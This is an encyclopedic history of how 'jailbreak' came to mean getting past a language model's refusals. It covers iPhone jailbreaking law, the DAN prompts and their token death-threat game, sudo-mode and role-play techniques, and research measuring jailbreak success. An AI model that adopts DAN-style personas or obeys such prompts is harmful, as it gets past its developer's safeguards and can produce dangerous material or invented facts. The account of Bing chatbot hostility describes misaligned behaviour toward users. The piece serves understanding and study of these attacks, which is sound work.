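# How "jailbreak" became the standard word for getting past a language model's refusals

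## From iPhones to ChatGPT: how the word was borrowed

In artificial intelligence, a jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. People found ways past these refusals on the day of release, and by the next day some of them were using the word "jailbreak" for what they were doing.

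Since 2007, "jailbreaking" in computing had mostly meant changing the software of a phone, especially an iPhone, to remove limits set by its maker. None of the people who applied the word to ChatGPT in that first week explained it, and none of the posts quoted below mentions a phone. The link to phones is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the phone sense was by far the most familiar and explanations for general readers in 2023 did start from the iPhone.

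### The locked phone

The metaphor may be older than the iPhone. On Unix, the family of operating systems from which the iPhone's software descends, an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, traditionally with the chroot command. FreeBSD, a Unix variant, has a stricter version called "jail", and breaking out of such a jail was a known trick before Apple made phones. It is uncertain whether the iPhone hackers took the word directly from there, but they would likely have known the term.

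Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 2007. At first, the only outside software it could run was web applications. In July 2008 Apple opened the App Store, which let owners install other companies' programs if Apple had approved them. Apple explained how it enforced this restriction in a filing to the US Copyright Office in early 2009. When the phone starts, a chip uses the cryptographic keys it holds to check the digital signature of the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks each application. Apple called this sequence the "chain of trust".

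A jailbreak broke the chain of checks from the bottom. PwnageTool, the most popular tool of the time, installed an altered bootloader with a forged signature that the chip accepted. That bootloader loaded an altered operating system without checking it. The altered system skipped the check on applications, so the phone would run whatever its owner put on it.

Some iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to install programs that Apple had not approved. Apple rejected applications for straining the phone network or using undocumented functions, and it also screened for sexual content and hate speech. Other owners wanted to switch from the phone's original mobile carrier. That is strictly a separate operation, called unlocking, but people often did the two together.

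### The 2010 exemption

Whether jailbreaking a phone was legal in the US depended partly on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, may exempt particular uses that do not themselves infringe copyright. In the round that began in 2008, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption for owners who modify a phone to run lawfully obtained software.

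Apple opposed it, telling the Copyright Office that people call these programs "jailbreaking" software because they "break" the protections around the phone's built-in software. This explanation doesn't cover the "jail" part of the word.

Apple mainly argued that the tools put altered versions of its bootloader and operating system on the phone, and that these versions, made without permission, were infringing derivative works. If that was right, the request had to fail. The rest of the filing concerned harm. The operating system shuts the phone down when it overheats, controls battery charging and limits the volume, so a clumsy modification could damage the device. It also controls the chip that connects to the telephone network. Pirated games, including Apple's own Texas Hold 'Em, ran only on jailbroken phones, and every owner who jailbroke a phone breached the software licence. Apple added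 that EFF's real target was Apple's business model, which a copyright proceeding was not meant to judge.

EFF replied that the check on applications protected a business decision and had nothing to do with any copyright in the phone's software. It argued that someone who buys a phone also owns the copy of the software on it and may adapt that copy under Section 117 of the Copyright Act. It also argued that the modification was fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Apple gave at least four reasons for rejecting the ownership argument, including that its licence had removed the right to adapt the software and that most owners downloaded someone else's modification instead of making their own.

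The Librarian granted the exemption on 26 July 2010. PBS NewsHour's *What New Library of Congress Rules Mean for Mashups, iPhone Jailbreaking* (2010) printed its wording the same day. The exemption covered breaking the lock for the "sole purpose" of making lawfully obtained applications work with the phone's software, so it did not protect piracy. It also did not require Apple to make jailbreaking easy or to honour the warranty of a jailbroken phone. Apple replied that the vast majority of its customers did not jailbreak and that the practice could make a phone unstable.

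The decision supports the idea of "my phone, my rules" more than its reasoning does. Falzone, in *Library of Congress*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the Library did not accept the ownership argument because it found the law on that point too confused. It relied instead on fair use, reasoning that private, non-commercial changes that let one program work with another were "innocuous at worst and beneficial at best", and that Apple could not use copyright to protect a restrictive business model.

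The ownership idea was also popular outside the legal documents. In its press release, EFF described jailbreaking as modifications that "liberate iPhones", noted that more than a million owners were said to have done it, and was pleased to have "helped free jailbreakers" from the law's reach. The release thus described both the phones and their owners as being freed. By 2010 the word had a sympathetic sense, in which the jailbreaker was an owner freeing a device they had paid for, over the objections of the company that sold it, and the US government had declined to treat this as a breach of Section 1201. Sony nonetheless sued George Hotz, a 21-year-old hacker, in 2011 for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3.

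### How a chatbot comes to refuse

ChatGPT's refusals come mainly from training, and nothing in it corresponds to the iPhone's signature check. After a model has learned to predict text, people write sample conversations for it and rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters reward polite refusals when users ask for help with a crime, the model tends to refuse such requests, including many that no rater saw.

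Training makes a model less likely to produce unwanted outputs but doesn't rule them out. Redwood Research, a safety group, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. It had to find and penalise about six thousand bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and a clever user could still get round the training.

Developers also give a model hidden instructions, which it receives before the user's first message. In ChatGPT's first week, users got it to repeat what seemed to be its own instructions. The text included a description of the model, the date, the month its knowledge ended and a note that web browsing was off. It had no list of forbidden subjects, which suggests that the refusals came from somewhere else. Developers can also run separate filters on the model's input and output. *Jailbroken* (2023), a research paper on why safety training fails, treats the training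 and the filters as parts of one effort to restrict a model to a safe subset of its abilities. The training, filters and hidden instructions together make up a model's safeguards, or guardrails.

Users could sometimes get past ChatGPT's refusals by rewording a request. The model might refuse a plain question but answer it when put as a poem or a scene in a play, presumably because its training had covered the plain form much better. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its announcement, warning that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

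The comparison with the phone is loosest in that a prompt that gets past a refusal doesn't alter the model. PwnageTool changed the iPhone's operating system, whereas a successful prompt only adds to one conversation, and the next person to open a new chat meets the same refusals.

### Names in use before ChatGPT

People had been getting past safeguards for some time without calling it jailbreaking. In 2022 Anthropic, a rival developer, published a paper on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It had recruited 324 crowd workers to try to get harmful replies from its models. In the company's own informal tests, staff asked a model to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive text. The researchers called these "roleplay attacks", a name that describes the technique without suggesting confinement. "Prompt injection", in use since September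 2022, also comes from computer security, but it refers to a different problem, in which instructions are hidden in text that an application processes.

No use of "jailbreak" dated before 30 November 2022 has turned up in the obvious places to look: discussions of GPT-3 (the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT), AI Dungeon (a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models) and Character.AI (a site where users talk to invented characters). This is weak evidence that nobody used the word earlier, since much of the talk about AI Dungeon and Character.AI may have taken place in chat servers that search engines don't reach, and somebody may well have used it there first.

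### The first week

The record for ChatGPT is better because so much of the discussion happened on Twitter, where each post's ID number encodes when it was posted. Learn Prompting's *Jailbreaking*, a page from a free online course on writing prompts, quotes several early tweets in its references. All times here are in UTC.

On the first evening, most people shared poems, computer code and imaginary Seinfeld scenes. Those who got past a refusal had no settled name for it. At 23:48 on 30 November, the user @NickEMoran posted an exchange that worked by insisting it was ChatGPT's duty to answer, with the comment "I kinda like this one even more!" A few minutes after midnight, another user reported "spicy" replies to controversial questions worded "surgically". At 06:34 on 1 December, @m1guelpf offered a way to "bypass" OpenAI's "alignment efforts" (alignment is the work of making a model behave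 as people intend).

At 12:10 the same day, @alicemazzy tweeted about having seen "a few people jailbreaking safeguards openai put on chatgpt" and wanting to try it. This is the earliest dated use of the word for ChatGPT found so far, but it does not show that @alicemazzy coined it. The tweet describes what other people were already doing, and it uses the word without quotation marks or explanation, as if readers would already know it. It is unclear from the surviving texts whether those other people had used the word too.

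The grammar of that tweet is slightly odd. An iPhone owner jailbreaks the phone, which is the thing being restricted, whereas here people were jailbreaking the safeguards, which are the restrictions. Later uses made the model the object of the verb. At 04:56 on 2 December @haus_cole posted "ChatGPT jailbreaking itself", with an exchange in which the model helped to defeat its own refusals. Four or five examples are too few to prove a trend, but the usage with the model as object lasted.

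Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, used the word to criticize OpenAI's precautions. He wrote that OpenAI probably thought it was trying hard, but it had nobody on its team as creative at breaking things as the combined internet, so the system got "jailbroken in a day". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and other subjects, used this comment to introduce "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day", a collection of the methods found by then, published on 2 December. The collection is full of jokes, but Mowshowitz's conclusion was serious. He argued that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and tuning the output will not remove the capability.

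To both writers, a jailbreak was evidence that a leading AI company could not reliably control what it had built, and the user who performed one was closer to a tester than to a liberator. The press release of 2010, by contrast, had sided with owners against a manufacturer. The word and much of its cheerfulness came from phone jailbreaking, but the writers' argument did not.

Several people who replied to Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong distanced themselves from the word by putting it in quotation marks. One argued that OpenAI must have known such methods would work on its model, since they were easy to find and the company had said as much. This commenter thought false statements were a much bigger problem than the "jailbreaking". Another, who also used quotation marks, expected the fault to be easier to fix than the model's tendency to make things up. Others in the thread used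 the word without quotation marks, along with "attack", "hack", "trick" and "loophole".

Simon Willison, a programmer who had been writing about prompt injection since September, used "jailbreaking" both with and without quotation marks in one post. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022), published on 4 December, described a game in which the player asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes and, when it refuses, has to talk it round. Willison first reported the word as other people's slang, saying he had "seen people refer to this overall process as 'jailbreaking' the model". Further down, he dropped the quotation marks and wrote that jailbreaking was "proving to be pretty easy". He also wrote of tricking the model, of workarounds and of a "form of attack" that he thought was subtly different from prompt injection. He guessed that nobody would be able to fix the problem.

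The methods also borrowed from programming. In several early ones, which Learn Prompting groups under "sudo mode", the user pretended to have special rights over the system. Sudo is the Unix command for running a program with another user's privileges, usually the administrator's. On 2 December @samczsun proposed a "kernel mode", named after the innermost part of an operating system. ChatGPT had no such modes, and the prompts only got it to act as if it did. But "jailbreak" would have come readily to mind for people who used terms like sudo and kernel when trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

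By 5 December, enough methods were circulating for a LessWrong contributor to collect them and test each with the same request, one that ChatGPT normally refused. Some still worked. One failed in its short form but succeeded in a longer one, and the contributor could not reproduce another, perhaps because OpenAI had already patched it. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) uses the term "jailbreaking methods" in its text, without putting it in quotation marks, but has the older and plainer verb "bypass" in its title. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, holds a copy of the post, which its editors filed under their own heading, "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease".

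## The DAN prompts and the argument over what was being freed

In mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Reddit user walkerspider posted the prompt that brought the word "jailbreak" to a wider public. The post appeared on the forum r/ChatGPT under the title "DAN is my new friend". DAN stands for "Do Anything Now".

Walkerspider asked ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, an AI that had "broken free of the typical confines of AI" and had no rules to follow. DAN could give the date, pretend to browse the internet and state unverified information. If the model went back to its usual manner, the user would type "Stay in character!" In the published examples, ChatGPT added this phrase to the end of its answers, presumably because it was in the prompt.

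The model had to answer each question twice, first as itself and then as DAN. When walkerspider asked for its thoughts on Hitler, it first answered that a text-based AI has no opinions. As DAN, it began by calling its thoughts "complex and multifaceted". The same model wrote both answers in a single reply, but readers could easily take the first for an official line and the second for a candid opinion.

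Walker, a 22-year-old college student who withheld his surname, told The Washington Post that he wanted to see whether he could get round the restrictions and show that they "aren't necessarily that strict" (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). He said other people had tried to turn ChatGPT evil, but his aim was "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" Getahun (2023) reported in *Breaking ChatGPT*, an article for the news site Insider, that Walker had spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and meant DAN to be neutral. Walker thought the restrictions were also blocking material that they probably should have let through.

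People can test a model's restrictions without any view of what lies behind them, but telling it to "be your real self" requires one. By March, people were arguing about what lay behind the restrictions.

### Walkerspider or Seabout?

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, instead attributes the first guide to making a DAN to the user Seabout, on 15 December 2022. But the post pictured there is titled "The Human version of DAN", which makes sense only if readers already knew of another version. It looks like a variant of walkerspider's prompt, since the wording is nearly the same but without the double answer.

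Walkerspider has the better claim to authorship. The Post and Insider interviewed him as the author, and Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* and Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* also credit him. These attributions are probably not independent, since the reporters were all reading the same forum.

When walkerspider asked for the day and time, ChatGPT, as DAN, gave the date as 14 December 2022, a day before Seabout's post. Kotaku took this for a wrong answer, and the prompt did invite ChatGPT to make things up. But in ChatGPT's first week, its hidden instructions had included the current date, so the model may have repeated it from there. This is weak evidence for walkerspider, but it agrees with the other evidence.

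### Patches, tokens and threats

Within days the prompt stopped working for some users. Walker and others suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN and was updating ChatGPT every week, so it is hard to know which changes were aimed at the prompt.

Users responded with new versions, numbered like software. AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December. Sinwarrior followed with DAN 2.5, after users noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made the model drop the character. DAN 3.0 came out on 9 January 2023. Its author, David Blunk, told Getahun that there was a "fun side" to breaking the rules, especially for people in computer security.

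DAN 5.0, which SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, added a game in which DAN began with 35 tokens, lost four for every refusal, and would "cease to exist" at zero. (These tokens were points in the game, not the fragments of text that engineers call tokens.) The game was make-believe. Users could not shut the model down, and in one exchange that circulated on Twitter the count appears as a typed reminder, "Down to 31 tokens". SessionGloomy wrote that the threat seemed to scare the model "into submission". Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model picks probable next words. On that account, the model gave in because doing so was a plausible way to continue a text that contained a death threat.

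It is unclear how well DAN 5.0 worked. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell got ChatGPT to adopt the persona and even to sound afraid, but could not get it to help him steal candy from a gas station. He found two Reddit comments reporting failure for every one reporting success, and compared the prompts to a religious ritual. Some failures may have come from OpenAI's updates, and some successes did not violate OpenAI's policies. In one much-shared example, DAN chose to sacrifice OpenAI's content policies to save a city from a nuclear bomb, but Gorrell noted that this answer doesn't obviously break those policies.

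### Free from whom?

Jailbreaking an iPhone in 2010 freed the phone and its owner. In the story that Walker wrote for DAN, the AI has escaped, which is closer to a literal prison break.

The DAN character escaped OpenAI's rules but came under the user's. The user could correct it at any moment and, from version 5.0, threaten it with death. SessionGloomy's later DAN Heavy was to do "exactly what I tell it, no more and no less", according to the part quoted in Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?*, a guide from 10 February 2023, left out the liberation story and described making DAN as "fighting back against the robots".

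The prompt writers mostly talked about their own freedom when they explained their motives. The user who wrote DAN 6.0, which followed three days after 5.0, said in Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* that he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" he saw in ChatGPT and wanted to remind everyone that there is always a way around "freedom restricting rules". Vice answered that the supposed biases were moderation, which kept the model from repeating the racism in its training data. SessionGloomy told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". He had earlier told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task" and a way to see how popular his post would get, and both accounts may be true. None of the DAN writers Getahun interviewed wanted to abolish the filters. Blunk thought OpenAI was right to take responsibility for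 its model but had made it "too restrictive".

Garbage Day noticed that enthusiasts also hoped jailbreaking would let out some objective truth contained in ChatGPT's answers. Some of the model's output encouraged this hope. A screenshot from 5 February shows a response in which ChatGPT says it cannot be its "true, unfiltered self", but the user had asked for a long, profane rant against OpenAI for censoring its abilities.

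By then people were using "jailbreak" freely for all this. The forum had a "Jailbreak hub", and on 5 February Justine Moore tweeted that Reddit users "have been jailbreaking it with a prompt called DAN". Her tweet drew almost 7,300 likes in a day, and The Grugq (2023), a newsletter on computer security, reprinted it the next day.

The prompts themselves adopted the word "jailbreak" later, at least in the versions that survive in these sources. It appears in neither the December text nor DAN 5.0. By August 2023, when *Do Anything Now*, a study of such prompts, came out, one version labelled its two answers CLASSIC and JAILBREAK. The meaning had also shifted slightly, from something the user does to the name of a voice in which the model replies.

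### The press reaches for the iPhone

Reporters had to explain the term to people who had never visited the forum. In February Vice wrote that users were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT "like you would an iPhone in order to use unsanctioned apps". Kotaku used "jailbroken" in its headline without quotation marks or explanation, but put quotation marks around it in the text. The Post defined a jailbreak as "a creative way to bypass the safeguards" and didn't mention phones. A press passage from early March, which Willison quoted on his blog, used the phrase "known as jailbreaking" for tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly.

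In April two widely read articles linked the word to iPhone jailbreaking. Wired described the removal of "artificial limitations" on phones and said that jailbreaking language models was similar. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, called the word "an homage" to the ways people get round restrictions on such devices. Metz's article, written for Bloomberg, also ran at Bloomberg Law as *Jailbreaking AI Chatbots Is the Tech Industry’s New Pastime* (2023), a headline that uses the word without explaining it. Metz did not name anyone who had intended an homage, so the comparison is good evidence of how journalists understood the word by April but not much evidence of how it arose.

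The comparison with jailbreaking a phone was also misleading. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, defined jailbreaking as "modifying a system to remove its restrictions and rules". That describes what happens to a phone, but a prompt doesn't modify the model. The article also called DAN the earliest known jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT models, although people had been using the word for other methods since the day after ChatGPT came out.

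Metz's main subject was Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. Early in 2023 he had set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors could add their own and vote on how well each one worked. Albert said that getting past a refusal was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Some of the answers he got were dangerous, including directions for building weapons. He also used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway, which ChatGPT would have written without a jailbreak. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, he gave a more political reason, saying that AI companies were deciding their models' values in private and that he wanted a public debate about it. A podcast interview with him on 20 April was titled *Why Jailbreaking ChatGPT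 Is A Public Good* (2023).

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, told Metz that Albert belonged to a tradition going back to phone phreaking, the hacking of telephone networks from the 1950s on. Phreakers got free calls by playing certain tones down the line. Technically, this is a closer comparison than jailbreaking an iPhone, because phreakers sent signals through the same channel that carried ordinary conversation, and the exchange responded as built, without being altered. A DAN prompt also arrives through the ordinary channel and leaves the system unchanged. But by 2023 far more readers had heard of jailbreaking a phone than of phreaking, and "jailbreak" was already in use.

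### Altman on the other side

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the iPhone comparison in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman on 20 March 2023. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman asked how to keep GPT from being "hacked or jailbroken". Altman replied that he had once worked on jailbreaking an iPhone, probably the first model, and had been delighted by it, but that it was now "very strange to be on the other side". Fridman told him he was "the man" now, and Altman agreed that it "kind of sucks".

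He then said that OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control within "very broad bounds", and suggested that the "whole reason for jailbreaking" was that the company had not yet worked out how to give them that control. He expected less need for jailbreaking as OpenAI solved that problem. People had mostly stopped jailbreaking iPhones, he said, partly because it had got harder and partly because "you can just do a lot of stuff now".

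This explains much of what people did with DAN. Many wanted swearing, dirty jokes or a political opinion. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament. A company could allow all of that, and Altman had said earlier in the interview that he too disliked "being scolded by a computer". The theory explains much less well why people asked for weapons instructions. OpenAI was unlikely to set bounds broad enough to allow those requests, so giving users more control would not satisfy the people making them. "Whole reason" is therefore too strong. Altman himself had said earlier in the interview that there would be more jailbreaks for a long time.

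His version of the comparison is also favorable to OpenAI. He describes the jailbreaker as a customer the product does not yet serve, much as Apple might have described someone who wanted an app it had not approved.

### "Stop calling it 'jailbreaking'"

Ten days before that interview, on 10 March, the LessWrong user Templarrr objected to the word itself in *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT* (2023). The post drew little attention, and GreaterWrong, another site for reading the forum, lists it with 7 points and nine comments. Templarrr called "jailbreak" a "terrible term" because it implies that the ordinary ChatGPT is a locked-up or faked version and that the prompt releases the real one.

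According to Templarrr, none of the model's personas is the real one. A language model has learned patterns from an enormous range of human writing, some of it kind and some of it hateful, and the prompt determines which manner it writes in. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has made most prompts produce the careful assistant, but a prompt like DAN is different enough to produce another persona. That persona is a different mask, "in no way more 'true' than previous one". Templarrr compared the model to a solid object that casts different flat images depending on the angle of the light, and proposed "switching the projection" as a neutral term.

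This describes the model well. The later DAN prompt with the two labels includes sample answers to the question of who won the 2022 World Cup. In the CLASSIC sample, the model doesn't know, because its knowledge stops in 2021. In the JAILBREAK sample, it names Brazil, although Argentina won. The prompt included an instruction to invent whatever the model did not know, so anyone who took the JAILBREAK answers for the honest ones would have been worse informed. When Vice's reporters tried DAN, ChatGPT agreed to play the persona but refused their requests "even as DAN", so it could evidently adopt the persona without losing the restrictions.

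The argument is less convincing as an objection to the word. One commenter had always taken "jailbreak" in the computing sense, as overcoming limits deliberately placed on a system, and found it "a perfect fit". Used that way, the word doesn't imply that the model has a hidden self. Templarrr answered that nothing in the model had ever been locked, since everything it could produce was already in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But an iPhone's processor could also run unapproved programs before the phone was jailbroken, and only Apple's checks stopped it. OpenAI had likewise tried to stop certain outputs, and users got them anyway.

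Templarrr made a stronger point that a new persona brings its own limits. ChatGPT playing an Italian mobster is probably a bad source of advice on breastfeeding. Another commenter said that calling a model "jailbroken" is a category error, because nothing inside it has changed. That objection is fair, but it applies more to the adjective "jailbroken" than to the verb "jailbreak".

One can also say that something lies behind the refusals without calling it a self. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who had got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities". A successful jailbreak is decent evidence for that, because it shows what a model can produce, though not what it secretly thinks.

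### The user's fault or the model's?

Another commenter on Templarrr's post disliked the word for a different reason. If a researcher gets Bing's chatbot to call them its enemy, the commenter argued, saying that the researcher "jailbroke" it suggests they did something unfair, when they have produced evidence that the chatbot was not friendly underneath. The commenter wanted people to call such a model misaligned instead. A third person added that if some combination of buttons made an iPhone turn the universe into paperclips (a stock example of AI catastrophe), nobody would call pressing them jailbreaking.

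*Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter*, another LessWrong post, puts the responsibility on the user. It argues that clever people engineer these exploits as techniques for misuse, and that the exploits reveal little about the model's alignment. We don't expect a kitchen knife to resist its owner. Con artists regularly trick people into acting against their values, and we don't conclude that the victims' values were bad.

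Several replies accepted part of this but made an exception for Bing, which had been hostile to users who had not tried to provoke it. One proposed judging a chatbot by how much effort it takes to make it misbehave, just as we call people violent if a mild insult is enough to make them attack, but not if it takes drugs. Another replied that a chatbot is software and should meet the standards of software security, where attacks can be systematic and anonymous.

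The effort test is sensible, and it separates unprompted hostility from a long role-play that the user wrote to get a forbidden answer. "Jailbreak" fits only the role-play. But effort is hard to measure once people share prompts. Walker spent an hour and a half on DAN, and everyone after him could copy it in seconds. A safeguard does not offer much protection if people can defeat it by copying a prompt, however much ingenuity the prompt took to write, and that is the developer's problem whatever one thinks of the user.

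The word "jailbreak" also doesn't settle who is to blame. Jailbreaking is something the user does, but iPhone jailbreakers were often cast as heroes, and in ChatGPT's first week Yudkowsky had used "jailbroken" to accuse OpenAI of carelessness. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State, told Pero that there will always be speeders on a highway and that we still expect the authorities to police it. Most people who use the word seem to have no difficulty holding both the user and the company responsible.

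### Pliny the Liberator

The DAN persona outlasted the prompts that first produced it. In March 2024, according to Know Your Meme, videos of people flirting with a spoken version of Dan spread on TikTok. The language of liberation has also survived. Its best-known user is a hacker who publishes jailbreaks for new models under the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, about a 2024 OpenAI model, distinguishes such work from red teaming that helps companies find their weak points, and links it to a school of thought focused on "liberating" AI and unlocking it for all users. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* includes Pliny under his pseudonym.

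## How researchers took up the word and defined it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and asked what they called the activity. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, while Reddit users were posting the first DAN prompts. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included academics, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

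The participants had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it "prompt engineering", four "red teaming", four "prompt injection", three "gaming", three "hacking" and only two "jailbreaking". They also used at least 18 other terms, including "fairness evaluation", "scrying" and "spellcasting", and one person answered with a picture.

This contrasts with ChatGPT's first week, when @alicemazzy used the word without explaining it and Mowshowitz put it in the title of *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. But the interviewers were asking about something broader than getting past a refusal. One interviewee described making a model produce something weird but harmless as "analyzing, probing, experimenting". That need not involve a refusal, so "jailbreaking" would have been the wrong word. When labelling passages in the interviews, the researchers listed jailbreaking as one strategy among many.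 Many interviewees also had technical jobs and knew older terms. The numbers are too small to rank the names, but they suggest "jailbreak" was not yet the default, even among enthusiasts.

Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming", partly because their interviewees meant no harm. They noted that people can jailbreak a model with good or bad intentions, whereas a red team is on the defenders' side. One interviewee described red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. That description also fits jailbreaking, so the two terms differed mainly in the motive they implied.

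The interviewees most often described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. Only a few described it as a captive, like the one who found it "difficult to get it to break out". The word "jailbreak" fits the captive metaphor because it refers to a prisoner's escape, but researchers would soon adopt it and use it mostly for attacks that resemble breaking into a fortress.

### The word enters the papers

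In its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that its training had made bad behaviour harder to elicit, but that there "still exist 'jailbreaks'" which produce content against its usage guidelines. The quotation marks suggest that OpenAI still regarded the word as slang. Its example was an adversarial system message, which is hostile text placed in the hidden instructions that developers building on the model can write themselves. Reddit users, by contrast, pasted DAN into the chat window. OpenAI concluded that it also had to monitor for abuse.

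The first paper with the word in its title is slightly hard to date, because authors can rename a paper after posting it. *Exploring AI Ethics of ChatGPT* (2023) dates from 30 January and was later given a title containing "Jailbreaking", but it still had the old title on 20 February. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had the word in its title by April.

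Li and colleagues described jailbreaking as using "tricky prompts to make ChatGPT evade programming restrictions". In this description, as in the DAN story, it is the model that evades the restrictions. They tested whether such prompts could extract personal information by asking ChatGPT for the email addresses of people at Enron, a collapsed energy company whose staff's emails have long been public and were probably in the training data. For 88 addresses that appear often in those emails, direct requests produced no correct answers on the first try. A jailbreak prompt produced 26, and a longer version, which staged part of the conversation in advance, produced 37. Taking the most common of five answers raised the longer version's total to 52. For 100 rarer addresses, no method produced a correct answer.

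So the method worked only where the model had probably memorized the address, and the paper described its success rates as not exceedingly high. Still, the experiment involved a risk to a third party, whose address the model might give away. The argument over iPhones had involved only Apple and phone owners, who fought over who controlled a device.

### 78 prompts and 31,200 queries

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, used the slang word for something they could count. In the spring of 2023 they took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's collection, and wrote five questions for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Combining every prompt with each of the 40 questions made 3,120 inputs. They ran each input five times on GPT-3.5 and five times on GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries, at a cost of about $400. They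 checked by hand whether the answers broke the rules.

They put the overall success rate at 86.3% and found GPT-4 harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. These figures apply only to the two models as they stood in early 2023. The study's design, which tested a set of prompts on a set of forbidden questions and reported the success rate as a percentage, remained in use after the results were out of date.

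Liu and colleagues also traced the word to software. Their study described jailbreaking as a conventional idea in that field, where hackers reverse engineer a system and "exploit the vulnerabilities to conduct privilege escalation", which means gaining rights that the system's owner or maker did not grant. This fairly describes what PwnageTool did to an iPhone. For language models, Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking more loosely, as getting around the limits placed on a model.

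They used "privilege escalation" again to name one of three types of prompt. "Pretending" prompts change the setting of a question, for instance by making it part of a role-play. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the question into a different task, such as continuing a story. "Privilege escalation" prompts invoke a "sudo mode", claim to come from a superior model or ask the model to simulate being jailbroken. They wrote that attackers who have "elevated their privilege level" can then ask anything.

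A prompt that invokes sudo mode is also a kind of pretending, in which the role is an administrator instead of a villain. The paper's counts don't fit the analogy with software jailbreaking well either. If jailbreaking in software is privilege escalation, one would expect most of the prompts to attempt it, but only about 18% did, while 97% used pretending (a prompt could belong to more than one type). The security vocabulary made the subject more respectable by linking it to an older field, but "role-play" describes the prompts better.

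*Do Anything Now* covered far more prompts. The latest version of the study includes 15,140 that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the platforms' users to decide what counted as one. On r/ChatGPT they looked for posts tagged "Jailbreak", and on r/ChatGPTJailbreak they considered every post.

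That is a reasonable way to study slang, and the authors reviewed the prompts. Three people also labelled a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly. So by the end of 2023 the word had a fairly stable meaning in practice, even though it was hard to define. The study's often-cited 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similar prompts found by software, not groups of people.

### Why safety training fails

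Most of this work described jailbreaks without explaining them. In *Jailbroken*, published in July 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work.

They called one of these "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict likely text, follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. To refuse, the model may then have to ignore an innocent-looking instruction or write an unlikely continuation. They thought DAN worked partly this way because it contains so many instructions about how to play the character.

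Their other reason was mismatched generalization. A model learns from an enormous variety of text, but its safety training covers much less. It may therefore understand a request written in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having been trained to refuse it.

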